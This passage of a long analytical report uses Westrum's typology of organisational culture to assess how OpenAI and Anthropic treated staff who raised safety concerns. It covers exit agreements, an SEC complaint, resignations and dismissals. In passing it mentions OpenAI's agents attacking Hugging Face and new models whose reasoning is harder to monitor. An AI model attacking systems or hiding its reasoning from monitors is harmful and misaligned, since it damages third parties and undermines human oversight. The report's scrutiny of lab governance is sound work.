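In July 2024 a further challenge became public, this time over whether the agreements kept people from talking to the government. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of securities, forbids companies to impede people who want to report possible violations to it. KKC's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the complainants' law firm, lists four alleged breaches:

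- nondisparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC
- a duty to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities
- a duty to keep secret agreements that themselves broke the law
- a waiver of the money that Congress intended as a reward for whistleblowers

Their lawyer said in *Statement of Stephen M. Kohn* (Kohn, 2024) that his firm also wanted an investigation of any misconduct that the agreements had frightened people out of disclosing. His clients are anonymous, and the letter to the SEC gave their number only as "one or more", according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the complaint adds new witnesses to those Piper had already found.

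The published 2024 release supports these allegations only in part. It expressly let leavers file charges with, and give information to, any state or federal agency, which counts against the first allegation. But it made them give up money from such proceedings, in terms broad enough that a leaver might have thought this included an SEC reward. The complaint also covered employment and severance agreements that may have had different wording.

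OpenAI answered in July that it had already removed the nondisparagement terms (Press Herald, 2024). On 1 August Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked Altman for the new agreements. He also asked how many employees had sought permission since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had allowed it. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to go to any government agency (Press Herald, 2024). Figures on the requests for permission would be unusually direct evidence of how OpenAI treats messengers, but none appear to be public.

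The SEC does not appear to have announced any outcome either. We can infer little from that, because regulators drop cases for many reasons and often do not comment on open ones. OpenAI's corrections would not have ruled out a penalty. In 2015 the SEC sanctioned the engineering company KBR over a confidentiality form that KBR had agreed to fix. The SEC still brings such cases, and in May 2026 it fined the shoe retailer Foot Locker over separation agreements that discouraged whistleblowing, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

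### Anthropic's severance agreements

Anthropic had also used nondisparagement clauses. In July 2024, after a user of the online forum LessWrong said so, co-founder Sam McCandlish confirmed there that Anthropic had included them by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this routine use conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the clauses since 1 June, about a week after OpenAI's reversal.

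McCandlish said that Anthropic had never tied the clauses to vested equity. This difference matters because a person who refused to sign lost severance pay but kept everything already earned. But Anthropic's remedy, as he described it, was narrower than OpenAI's. People could now say that they had signed, and Anthropic would not enforce the clause against anyone raising safety concerns. OpenAI's release covered criticism of any kind, unless the agreement was mutual.

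### Policy or boilerplate

A company's lawyers usually draft exit papers to protect it as widely as they can, and busy executives sign what the lawyers give them. OpenAI's contracts could have come about this way, without anyone deciding to silence critics. The cases of Anthropic, KBR and Foot Locker make this more plausible, because these very different organisations all had restrictive clauses in their paperwork. A nondisparagement clause by itself is therefore weak evidence of which of Westrum's types a lab belongs to.

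Boilerplate is a much weaker explanation for the threat to vested equity. Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law about the agreement and the conduct around it. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, called a threat to claw back vested equity "egregious and unusual". Boilerplate explains the behaviour of OpenAI's staff even less well, because they chose to refuse the extra week and to make a new threat when the man with the lawyer resisted the old one.

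OpenAI says it never carried out the threat, and no case of it doing so has come to light. This counts only slightly in its favour, because a company seldom has to carry out a threat that makes nearly everyone sign. Meta went further in 2025, when it enforced a nondisparagement clause against its former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams.

All of this evidence concerns departing employees. The contracts cannot show how a manager at OpenAI responded when a researcher reported that a model had failed a test, and a company could in principle listen well to its staff and still bully them when they left. The emails are closer to showing how OpenAI treated messengers. Departing employees who objected were reporting a problem, although that problem was the contract itself, and OpenAI's representatives responded with deadlines and warnings.

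Going "by the book" is typical of a bureaucratic organisation, while changing the threat to suit the person looks more like a pathological one. The evidence counts clearly against calling OpenAI's handling of departures "generative", but it does not settle whether "bureaucratic" or "pathological" fits better.

### The response to exposure

OpenAI's reaction best fits the global fix among Westrum's six responses. The spokesperson's line about reality was public relations, and Altman's apology the next day promised new wording. But within a week of Piper's first report, the company had changed its standard exit papers for everyone and was writing to former staff to release them from nondisparagement, when it could have settled quietly with the few who had complained.

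OpenAI's response does not qualify as inquiry, because the company published no account of who had put the provisions into the documents, why nobody had stopped them in five years, or who had authorised the threat about tender offers. It may have looked into these questions privately.

Westrum links global fixes to generative organisations, but this fix is weak evidence that OpenAI was one. According to Vox, the first report had caused an uproar inside the company, and keeping the clause would have harmed OpenAI more than dropping it, so a lab of any type would probably have dropped it. The weeks before the report are a better test, because by Kwon's account his team already knew about the clause, and no journalist had yet put pressure on the company. OpenAI kept using the old language during those weeks. It may have been redrafting the papers, which takes time, but it could have stopped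 sending out the old ones within an afternoon.

### What earlier silence was worth

The clauses also change what an outsider should infer from how little former OpenAI staff said against the company before May 2024. In the invented case of 200 former employees who were free to speak, silence from all of them favoured "generative" over "pathological" by about 500 to 1. If a contract at both labs had kept 99 of every 100 critics quiet, the same silence would have been almost no evidence, favouring "generative" by only about 1.06 to 1.

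By Kwon's dating, former employees' silence should be discounted from 2019 onward. That period includes the departure of Anthropic's founders and November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" and then took him back. Former employees who could have supported or contradicted the board had reason to fear for their equity if they spoke. Because the terms were secret, outsiders did not know to discount this silence.

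The contract does not explain every former employee's silence, though. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed former staff who might still be bound, but some names had to be removed. Geoffrey Irving, research director of the UK AI Safety Institute, was among several who said they had never signed. Another former employee had left before any equity vested, so OpenAI had none to threaten. If people like these kept quiet, they had some other reason, perhaps that they had no complaint.

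An outsider can infer more from former employees' silence since May 2024 than from earlier silence, but still less than if they could speak freely. Under the 2024 release they also promised to keep OpenAI's "proprietary information" confidential, a term that covered its policies, practices, staffing and operational procedures, and the May announcements did not mention lifting that duty. A former researcher may therefore be free to say that OpenAI is reckless but not to give the details that would help classify the lab, such as which test a model failed and what the manager did about it. In June 2024 current and former employees of several labs raised this problem in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

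## Resignation statements by safety researchers

Despite such constraints, several people who left OpenAI and Anthropic have publicly explained why. Nine of them drew particular attention between 2024 and October 2026. Their statements mix three kinds of claim, although journalists tend to treat them as one continuing story about safety staff losing faith. Some claims are about how managers and colleagues received a concern. Others are about resources and priorities, such as how much computing power a safety team got. The rest object to the race to build AI that is smarter than people.

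In a resignation statement, only the claims about how people at the lab responded to a concern are direct evidence of its Westrum type, because a lab of any type can give a team less than it asks for or pursue a strategy that some of its staff reject.

| Who, lab and date | How people received concerns | Resources and priorities | The whole enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, from April 2024 | A safety board did nothing about an unapproved test; "chilling effect" on publishing | – | OpenAI is racing recklessly towards AGI |
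| Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Long disagreement with leaders, but no account of their answers | Team short of computing power; products ahead of safety | Inherently dangerous, so OpenAI must put safety first |
| William Saunders, OpenAI, from July 2024 | – | New products first; security holes open for long periods | OpenAI may not be ready for AGI in time |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Too many constraints on publishing | – | No lab is ready for AGI |
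| Steven Adler, OpenAI, January 2025 | – | – | The race is a very risky gamble |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | – | Constant pressure to set aside what matters most | The world is in peril |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI, February 2026 | – | Advertising gives OpenAI reasons to override its own rules | – |
| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Leaders more frightened in private than in public | Competition pushes labs to cut corners | Private companies should not take this gamble |
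| David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Staff too busy to consider big changes | Sprinting from launch to launch | Trial and error guarantees failures, and they are growing |

The column on how people received concerns has the least detail, and only Kokotajlo's entry describes a particular event. He told the New York Times in June 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint board to review new models before release. He said that in 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider launch when it found out. Microsoft first denied the story, then confirmed that it had run such a test without prior review and said the board approved it later. Kokotajlo had the story second-hand, but he gave enough detail for Microsoft to check it. If he is right about the board, its members neglected a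 clear breach of their own procedure.

### Publishing limits, security holes and advertising

Kokotajlo also told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" inside OpenAI on research about the risks of AGI. Brundage, who led a team advising on how ready OpenAI and the world were for AGI, made the milder complaint that limits on publishing had become too much for him. He gave this as one of his reasons for leaving, though he wrote that some limits were reasonable in industry. Both men worked on policy and governance, so they may have had the same few papers in mind. A company can also restrict what it publishes for commercial reasons while its staff argue freely among themselves.

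Brundage's best-known line is that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready" for AGI. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* quoted it alongside his warning that rivalry with China encourages corner-cutting. An outsider who saw only the quotation would take it for an accusation, but Brundage wrote in the same post that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find the line controversial. Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, reported the departure together with a former researcher's claim that OpenAI had broken copyright law, and wrote that both cases raised serious questions about the company's culture, a conclusion that Brundage's post does little to support.

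Saunders spent three years at OpenAI, and said in July 2024 that he had resigned because he did not want to work for the Titanic of AI. In September he told a US Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had, for long periods, had security holes that would have let him or hundreds of other engineers steal its most advanced models. He did not say whether anyone had noticed the holes at the time or reported them to managers, so it is unclear how his claim bears on Westrum's types. It would be a clear case of neglect if managers had failed to act on engineers' reports, but poor security if nobody had noticed the holes for months.

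Adler had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years. His statement, which Fortune (2025) covered, was about the industry as a whole, so it does not distinguish one lab from another. He said that no lab knows how to make very capable AI do what people intend, that racing makes it less likely that anyone will find out in time, and that even a lab that wanted to be responsible would feel pressure from rivals who cut corners.

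Sharma led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) notes that he gave no specific reason for leaving, and quotes his remark that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let "our values govern our actions". The remark was not only about Anthropic. In the next sentence, which Intelligibberish's *The People Building AI Keep Quitting and Warning Us* (2026) includes, Sharma said he had seen this in himself and in society at large as well as in the organisation. He also mentioned constant pressure at Anthropic to set aside what matters most, but did not say who applied it or what anyone gave up.

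Hitzig announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about the advertisements OpenAI was introducing in ChatGPT. According to Tech Brew (2026), she argued that people had confided in the chatbot to an unprecedented degree, and that a business built on advertising would give OpenAI strong incentives to override its own rules. OpenAI says it will label the advertisements and that they will not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig was predicting what OpenAI would do, so her essay describes no event that could help place the company in Westrum's typology.

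### Leike and the shortage of computing power

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company created in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Both resigned in May 2024. Leike then said in a thread on X that safety had lost out to products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He said he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached a breaking point. He also said that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for some months and had sometimes struggled to get computing power.

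Leike's complaint about computing power is the easiest part of his thread to check, because OpenAI had made a public pledge. It promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years, which is narrower than the 20% of the company's computing resources that Lawfare describes. The pledge set no yearly schedule, so the team could have run short in early 2024 without OpenAI breaking its word. But Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about six people, that leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests and that it had never come near the promised share. So Leike was probably right about the shortage.

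A shortage of computing power is only indirect evidence about information culture. Leaders might have denied the team chips because they did not want to hear what it would find, which would resemble Westrum's encapsulation. They might also have read its proposals carefully and decided that a product needed the chips more. Leike's thread does not help distinguish these possibilities, because he did not say how the leaders explained their refusals or whether they acted on what his team reported. But he said he had argued with them for a long time, and he remained head of alignment throughout, which counts against outright suppression, at least of someone so senior.

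Altman replied the same day, thanking Leike, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do on safety, and promising a longer post. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published it the next day on behalf of both. He listed earlier work on safety and said that the future would be harder and that there was no proven playbook for reaching AGI. He mentioned neither the computing power nor the disagreement over priorities. Gillespie and Reader, in the British study of hospitals' replies to patients, would have coded this as evading the specific issue. Altman's concession of the general point was easy to make and only slightly better than a denial.

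OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team almost immediately. According to Lawfare, the best explanation was that the company no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its research groups. It gave a similar reason two years later, when Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, left. WIRED quoted the executive Mark Chen as saying that safety work should be "integrated with frontier-model development". Integration could bring safety staff closer to the people who decide on releases, but it could also leave them reporting to managers whose success depends on shipping. James Reason's conditions for good reporting include separating the people who collect reports from those who can punish, and integration makes that separation harder to keep.

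### Coxon's comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic

Unlike most of the nine, Jacob Coxon worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic. He researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, and was not on a safety team. He announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, in a thread that CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes at length. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing to superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. At OpenAI, he said, "many have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said people at Anthropic understand the stakes but feel they must reach superintelligence first, because they trust nobody else to be responsible.

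*Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) omits the word "many" from its summary of the thread, so a remark about many OpenAI employees becomes one about the company's staff in general. The original remark is ambiguous about why these employees had not absorbed the stakes. Nobody might have told them, they might have heard the arguments and found them weak, or they might have been busy with other work. Only the first would be a failure of information flow.

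Coxon resigned from Anthropic, but his account suggests that information flows rather well there, which is what Westrum's typology assesses. If he is right, nearly everyone at the company has heard the worst news about the technology, and people discuss it. Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with him the following day. He objects to what the company does with this knowledge. He called entering the last stage of the race a gamble that no one should launch "from a private company's Slack". In an interview with Mills (2026) in *Scoop*, he said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but feared that it would. The only hint of distorted information was his remark that people there sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped to justify pushing ahead.

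A company where many staff talk openly about their fear of human extinction might still be slow to act when an engineer reports that next week's release has skipped a test. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he described no case of the company handling such a report well or badly.

The timing may also have exaggerated the contrast. Coxon must have left OpenAI by about May 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and he was at Anthropic during the attack and the alarm that followed across the industry. By September, OpenAI's staff may have taken the stakes more seriously than they did when he worked with them. He had also moved to Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety, so he may have had different expectations of the two companies.

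Anthropic had not issued a corporate reply when The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* covered the resignation. It did let senior staff endorse the researcher under their own names, which is arguably a better answer than a press statement. But nobody speaking for Anthropic addressed his central claim, that the company should not be making this decision on its own.

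### Robinson on trial and error

David Robinson's essay appeared in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, quotes his description of his former colleagues as smart, hard-working people who "try to make good choices". His complaint is about the method and the pace. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), the argument goes roughly as follows:

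- OpenAI releases a system, looks for problems, and improves its guardrails in response.
- This method guarantees periodic failures, because a problem has to show itself before anyone fixes it.
- The failures grow as the systems become more capable.
- So AI companies should work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow planning, so that one human error cannot cause a disaster.

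A hypothetical example shows why he cares about redundancy. If each launch has a 10% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one serious failure over 12 launches is 1 − 0.9¹², or 72%. A second safeguard that independently catches nine in ten of these failures would cut the risk to 1% per launch and about 11% over all 12. The reduction would be smaller if the safeguards weren't independent, and two checks by the same overworked team may miss the same things.

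OpenAI has made the opposite case. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a commentary by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the company's argument for "iterative deployment". OpenAI argues that if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and that releasing systems early also gives society time to adapt. After leaving the company, Brundage objected in Fortune (2025) to its accompanying suggestion that it had been over-cautious with GPT-2, an early language model. He argued that OpenAI had released the model step by step, sharing lessons as it went. Brundage, though a critic of OpenAI, was therefore defending a careful version of the approach that Robinson attacks.

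They disagree mainly about how fast the damage from failures grows compared with what OpenAI learns from them. If each generation of models fails half as often but does three times as much damage when it fails, the expected damage rises by half. If the damage per failure only doubles, the expected damage stays the same. Robinson points to OpenAI's recent incidents as evidence that the damage is growing, but a few incidents cannot show how fast.

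Aviation and nuclear power also learned from accidents, and the successful reporting schemes Reason describes depended on near-misses. Trial and error can therefore fit a generative culture, provided people investigate small failures thoroughly enough to prevent large ones. Robinson's most relevant remark to Westrum's typology is that he and his colleagues were so busy sprinting that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes, let alone make them. This describes a company that fixes faults but seldom inquires into them. The typology has no obvious category for an organisation too rushed to listen. Neglect is the nearest, but here the cause would be haste rather than attachment to rules.

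Robinson wondered whether he should have stayed and fought for changes to staffing and culture. That suggests he had not pushed for them very hard. If so, his experience cannot show how OpenAI's leaders would have responded. On 12 occasions, his job put him between the teams that tested models and the public reports on the results, so he was well placed to notice if managers were hiding bad findings. He does not accuse them of this in the published quotations, which is modest evidence against suppression of test results at OpenAI, though a duty of confidentiality could also explain his silence.

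OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. He listed tighter security for research and testing, more work with outside evaluators, and better live monitoring. Constantin reported that OpenAI had shelved a model that same week because it failed the company's safety tests, and The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) mentions a pause in training. Because some of the reply was easy to check, it is stronger evidence than a general assurance. But Pusateri did not address haste or staffing. Robinson had written that he never met a colleague with experience of flying aeroplanes safely or running reactors, and OpenAI could have rebutted this by naming one.

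### Leavers who praised OpenAI

Other well-informed people spoke well of OpenAI when they left. John Schulman, a co-founder, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to focus on alignment research. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support for that research at OpenAI, and that the company's leaders had been very committed to investing in it. This contradicts the impression Leike had given three months earlier. Schulman was joining a competitor, so he had nothing obvious to gain from praising OpenAI except good relations with former colleagues. The two accounts may differ because the men needed different amounts of computing power or had different access to the people who allocated it.

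When Sutskever left OpenAI, he said he was confident that it would build safe and beneficial AGI. His statement deserves less weight than Schulman's because Sutskever was reportedly bound by a nondisparagement agreement.

The fullest favourable account is *Reflections on OpenAI*, a blog post of July 2025 by Calvin French-Owen. He had spent a year at OpenAI as an engineer and helped build Codex, its coding agent. He said he did not leave because of any personal drama. He described a company where good ideas could come from anyone, people acted on them without asking permission, and executives joined discussions on Slack. When his team needed help to meet the Codex launch date, it asked the managers of the ChatGPT engineers, and two people arrived the next day. In Westrum's terms, this is high cooperation and easy bridging between groups.

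French-Owen also thought outsiders underestimated how many people at OpenAI worked on safety. Most of them dealt with practical risks, such as abuse, self-harm and bioweapons, and fewer with scenarios in which AI seeks power. OpenAI published little of this work, and he thought it should publish more. He found the company very secretive, and said it restricted access to some information even among staff.

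French-Owen's account and Leike's can both be accurate. French-Owen asked for help with a product launch and got it overnight. Leike asked for computing power for research that might produce results in several years and had to struggle for it. Outsiders would expect to hear both accounts if OpenAI was generative mainly when shipping products.

### Money, new employers and publicity

Readers have good reason to ask what a departing researcher stands to gain. After Robinson's essay, one person on X proposed that everyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold, according to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. The proposal reflects a suspicion that people start acting on principle once they are rich.

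Wealth may well affect when people speak, but it is little evidence of whether they are right. People with money can more easily criticise any lab they leave, whether it is generative or pathological. Wealth does weaken the inference that critics must feel strongly because they gave up money to speak. Kokotajlo has the strongest claim to sincerity by this measure, because he believed he was giving up most of his family's wealth. Coxon told Mills that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic equity vested, so he had nothing to gain from its valuation. He still held equity in OpenAI, but he criticised that company at least as harshly. Warnings about superhuman systems could also advertise how powerful the product is, but Coxon's call for a possible temporary ban on improving models fits poorly with that motive.

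A researcher's next job can also give them an interest in how people see their former employer or AI risk. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of his thread, and Anthropic benefits when people think OpenAI is careless. He may have chosen Anthropic because he believed what he wrote, so the move is only a reason for caution. Kokotajlo later founded a group that forecasts the future of AI, and his standing there depends partly on people taking the danger of AI seriously. Coxon, by contrast, said he was leaving the industry altogether.

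The size of a statement's audience is almost worthless as evidence of a developer's culture. Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within days, but Fortune (2026) pointed out that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, attributed the difference to timing and to the attention that fear attracts, and said Coxon had stumbled into an already volatile situation. Robinson disclosed that he had hired a public relations firm but insisted that the decision to speak was his alone. Such a firm can sharpen a phrase like "culture is broken", so outsiders should give more weight to claims that OpenAI could disprove, such as the one about his colleagues' experience.

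Professional background affects what a witness can judge. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* (2026) notes that Robinson was neither a programmer nor a data scientist. It still describes him as a promising narrator, because he joined in 2023 sceptical of both the enthusiasts and the prophets of doom, and changed his mind after seeing the work up close. It also questions whether anyone could spend three years at such a company without absorbing its assumptions. Robinson's views on pace, staffing and procedure rest on direct experience, but he depends more on what colleagues told him when judging how dangerous the models may become.

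### Counting departures

Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and now had about 16. The common claim that about half of them had left comes from this statement. The article named ten of those who had left, including Leike, Sutskever and Schulman.

A fall from 30 to 16 is far more than ordinary turnover. If each of the 30 had independently had a 15% chance of leaving, the chance of 14 or more departures would have been about 1 in 26,000. But colleagues do not leave independently, and when a team loses both its leaders and the company then dissolves it, many members will go at the same time, whatever the reason. The fall therefore shows that something happened to this group, but it does not identify the cause.

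The denominator is also uncertain. Kokotajlo had left in April, so his August figure must have come partly from people still at the company. It also depends on who counts as working on AGI safety. OpenAI could reasonably include many people who work on misuse of current models, which would make the share who left much smaller. OpenAI had a little over 1,000 employees when French-Owen joined that May, so the 14 departures were a little over 1% of all staff, though nearly half of one specialised group. The larger percentage is the relevant one for judging how OpenAI treated its AGI safety researchers.

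Half of xAI's founding members had left by February 2026, Tech Brew reported, after Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba left within two days of each other. The company had only 12 founders, so this striking fraction amounts to six people over about two and a half years. Wu and Ba posted friendly farewells, while Elon Musk suggested that the departures were his decision. In these statements, none of them described how xAI treats bad news.

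Comparing labs by their number of public critics has the same problem. Nolan observed that Anthropic had largely escaped such rebukes before Coxon, with most aimed at OpenAI. Of the nine people in the table, seven left OpenAI and two left Anthropic. The share of leavers who became critics would therefore be the same at both companies if OpenAI had three and a half times as many leavers in those years. Neither company appears to publish its number of leavers, and the table includes only the best-known critics.

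## Dismissals of staff who had raised concerns or shared information

People who resign usually choose the moment and give their own reasons. In a dismissal the lab's managers decide, so it can show directly how they treat a messenger, provided outsiders can find out what it was for. They seldom can. Suppose an engineer tells an outside evaluator that a model failed a safety test, and loses the job a month later. There are at least three possible explanations:

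- **The message.** Managers wanted to punish the bad news, and would have done so even if the engineer had taken it only to the board.
- **The channel.** They would have dismissed anyone who sent confidential files outside, whatever was in them.
- **Something unrelated.** The engineer had been fiddling expenses.

Westrum uses "shooting the messenger" to mean only punishing people for what they report. A developer can punish staff for the channel they used and still have a just culture in James Reason's sense, if they knew the rule and had another way to get the problem heard.

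### Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, April 2024

*OpenAI reportedly fires two staff for information leaks* (Hemmadi, 12 April 2024) relayed a report in The Information that OpenAI had dismissed Aschenbrenner, a member of the Superalignment team, and Izmailov, who worked on reasoning. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, according to Silicon UK, but OpenAI did not say what the two had allegedly leaked. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* speculated that the leaks concerned Q*, a reasoning project the press had reported on some months earlier. It also noted that Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman.

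Aschenbrenner gave his own account in a June interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that in 2023 he wrote a memo arguing that OpenAI's security was far too weak to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Colleagues and a couple of leaders mostly found it helpful. After a serious security incident some weeks later, he sent it to a couple of board members, and the personnel department gave him a formal warning for doing so. When OpenAI fired him the following spring, he said, the company told him that the memo was why he was being fired rather than warned again.

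Leopold Aschenbrenner said the leak was a document of ideas about safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback. He said that he had first removed anything sensitive and that colleagues shared documents this way all the time. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, introducing the story in *OpenAI #8*, qualified the details with "at least according to Leopold". OpenAI told the New York Times in July that the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised did not lead to his dismissal, and it disputed his description of its security.

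If Aschenbrenner reported the conversation correctly, OpenAI stated its motive itself, but the public has only his word for it. Izmailov's case, however, suggests that OpenAI did care about the leak itself, because he lost his job at the same time and is not known to have sent the board anything. He does not appear to have given a public account.

The warning is better evidence of OpenAI's information culture than the dismissal. A company's board oversees its managers, so a memo to board members stays inside the organisation. John Houbolt bypassed his superiors at NASA in much the same way, and NASA adopted his plan. If OpenAI did discipline Aschenbrenner for writing to the board, it punished him for using a channel that a healthy company would want open, and the leak does not justify that punishment.

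### Ryan Beiermeister, January 2026

Beiermeister was a senior executive responsible for product policy at OpenAI. The Wall Street Journal reported in February 2026 that the company had fired her in early January over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* pointed out that the firing came right after she had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, which would allow sexual conversations, and had raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI told the Journal that her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised.

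Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the accuser said, who investigated, or what they found. A decent employer would keep most of this private to protect the accuser, so OpenAI's silence is nearly as likely if the charge is true as if it is a pretext. Beiermeister could also have been right about the adult mode and still have treated a colleague unfairly. This evidence should barely change an outsider's view of the dismissal.

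### Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, October 2026

The third case is much better documented, because both sides have argued it in public. On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) found that some newspapers called the recipient an advocacy group and others called it a firm, and that none named it. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, said it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers". At that point nobody outside the company knew what information the researchers had allegedly shared.

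Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had also asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang managed programmes on the safety team. On 8 October Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, wrote to the company's safety committees, and posted the letter publicly. They denied being the source of a story in The Information about new OpenAI models whose reasoning is harder to monitor. They gave a separate explanation for each of them:

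- Korbak had tried to follow OpenAI's policies on outside contacts as they stood, while the company was still working them out during the investigation.
- Balesni had been negotiating with other companies over commitments to keep models monitorable. He did so in discussion with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting. She asked the IT department to remove it, and IT failed to do so. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

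Korbak added on X that OpenAI had told him only verbally why it was firing him. The reason was the way he had communicated with METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. A guard took his badge and walked him out.

OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It called the violations a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026). It said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, and it praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas. OpenAI did not directly answer TechCrunch's questions about which policies they had broken and how it protects staff who raise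 concerns, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026).

Further details emerged on 22 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026), the Journal reported that OpenAI's security staff had asked the researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that OpenAI regarded as unapproved, though it said this was not the sole reason for the dismissals. The disappearing messages are awkward for the researchers because they destroy the record that could have cleared them, but they are also an ordinary precaution among people who handle secrets.

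Several different reasons for three simultaneous dismissals need not mean that OpenAI was looking for pretexts. Its first statement already mentioned both "accessing and handling" information, which covers Wang's email as well as contact with outsiders. An investigation that starts from one leak will also turn up other breaches among the people it examines. OpenAI has never said what information the three mishandled. METR and Greenblatt know what they received, so either could help to settle whether it was sensitive.

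### Telling the message from the channel

Four facts would help an outsider to decide between the explanations.

**Timing** is weaker evidence of retaliation than it looks, although it is what journalists notice first. Raising concerns is part of a safety researcher's job. Suppose a researcher raises a serious concern every three months on average, at random moments. If the company dismisses them for an unrelated reason, there is still a 48% chance that they raised a concern in the previous 60 days. Even if every retaliatory dismissal came within 60 days of a concern, that timing would be only about twice as likely in a retaliatory dismissal as in an unrelated one.

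**Whether the person had tried internal channels** matters because a lab can fairly object to an outside disclosure only if it had given the person a way to raise the problem internally. A lab can more easily justify firing someone solely for going to a journalist if no manager had heard of the problem. If managers had already ignored it, the lab's neglect helped cause the breach.

**How the lab treated others who broke the same rule** is probably the best test of whether criticism influenced a dismissal. In an invented example, 40 employees use an unapproved messaging app, and ten of them have criticised the company in public. The company dismisses three people for using the app, and all three are critics. If it had picked the three at random from the 40, the chance that all would be critics is 10/40 × 9/39 × 8/38, or about 1.2%. The result would be much weaker evidence if security staff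 had searched only the critics' phones, though the company would then need to explain why it searched only those.

Whether the lab fixed the reported problem is better evidence of how it handles information than of how it treats the people who report it. A lab can unjustly dismiss the person who reported a fault and still repair the fault, which means the information got through. If it dismisses the person and leaves the fault, the case looks like suppression, unless the report was wrong.

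| | Aschenbrenner | Beiermeister | Korbak, Balesni and Wang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | By his account, a warning soon after the memo reached the board; dismissal months later | Soon after she opposed the adult mode | Weeks after public criticism, but also weeks after a leak and METR's inquiry |
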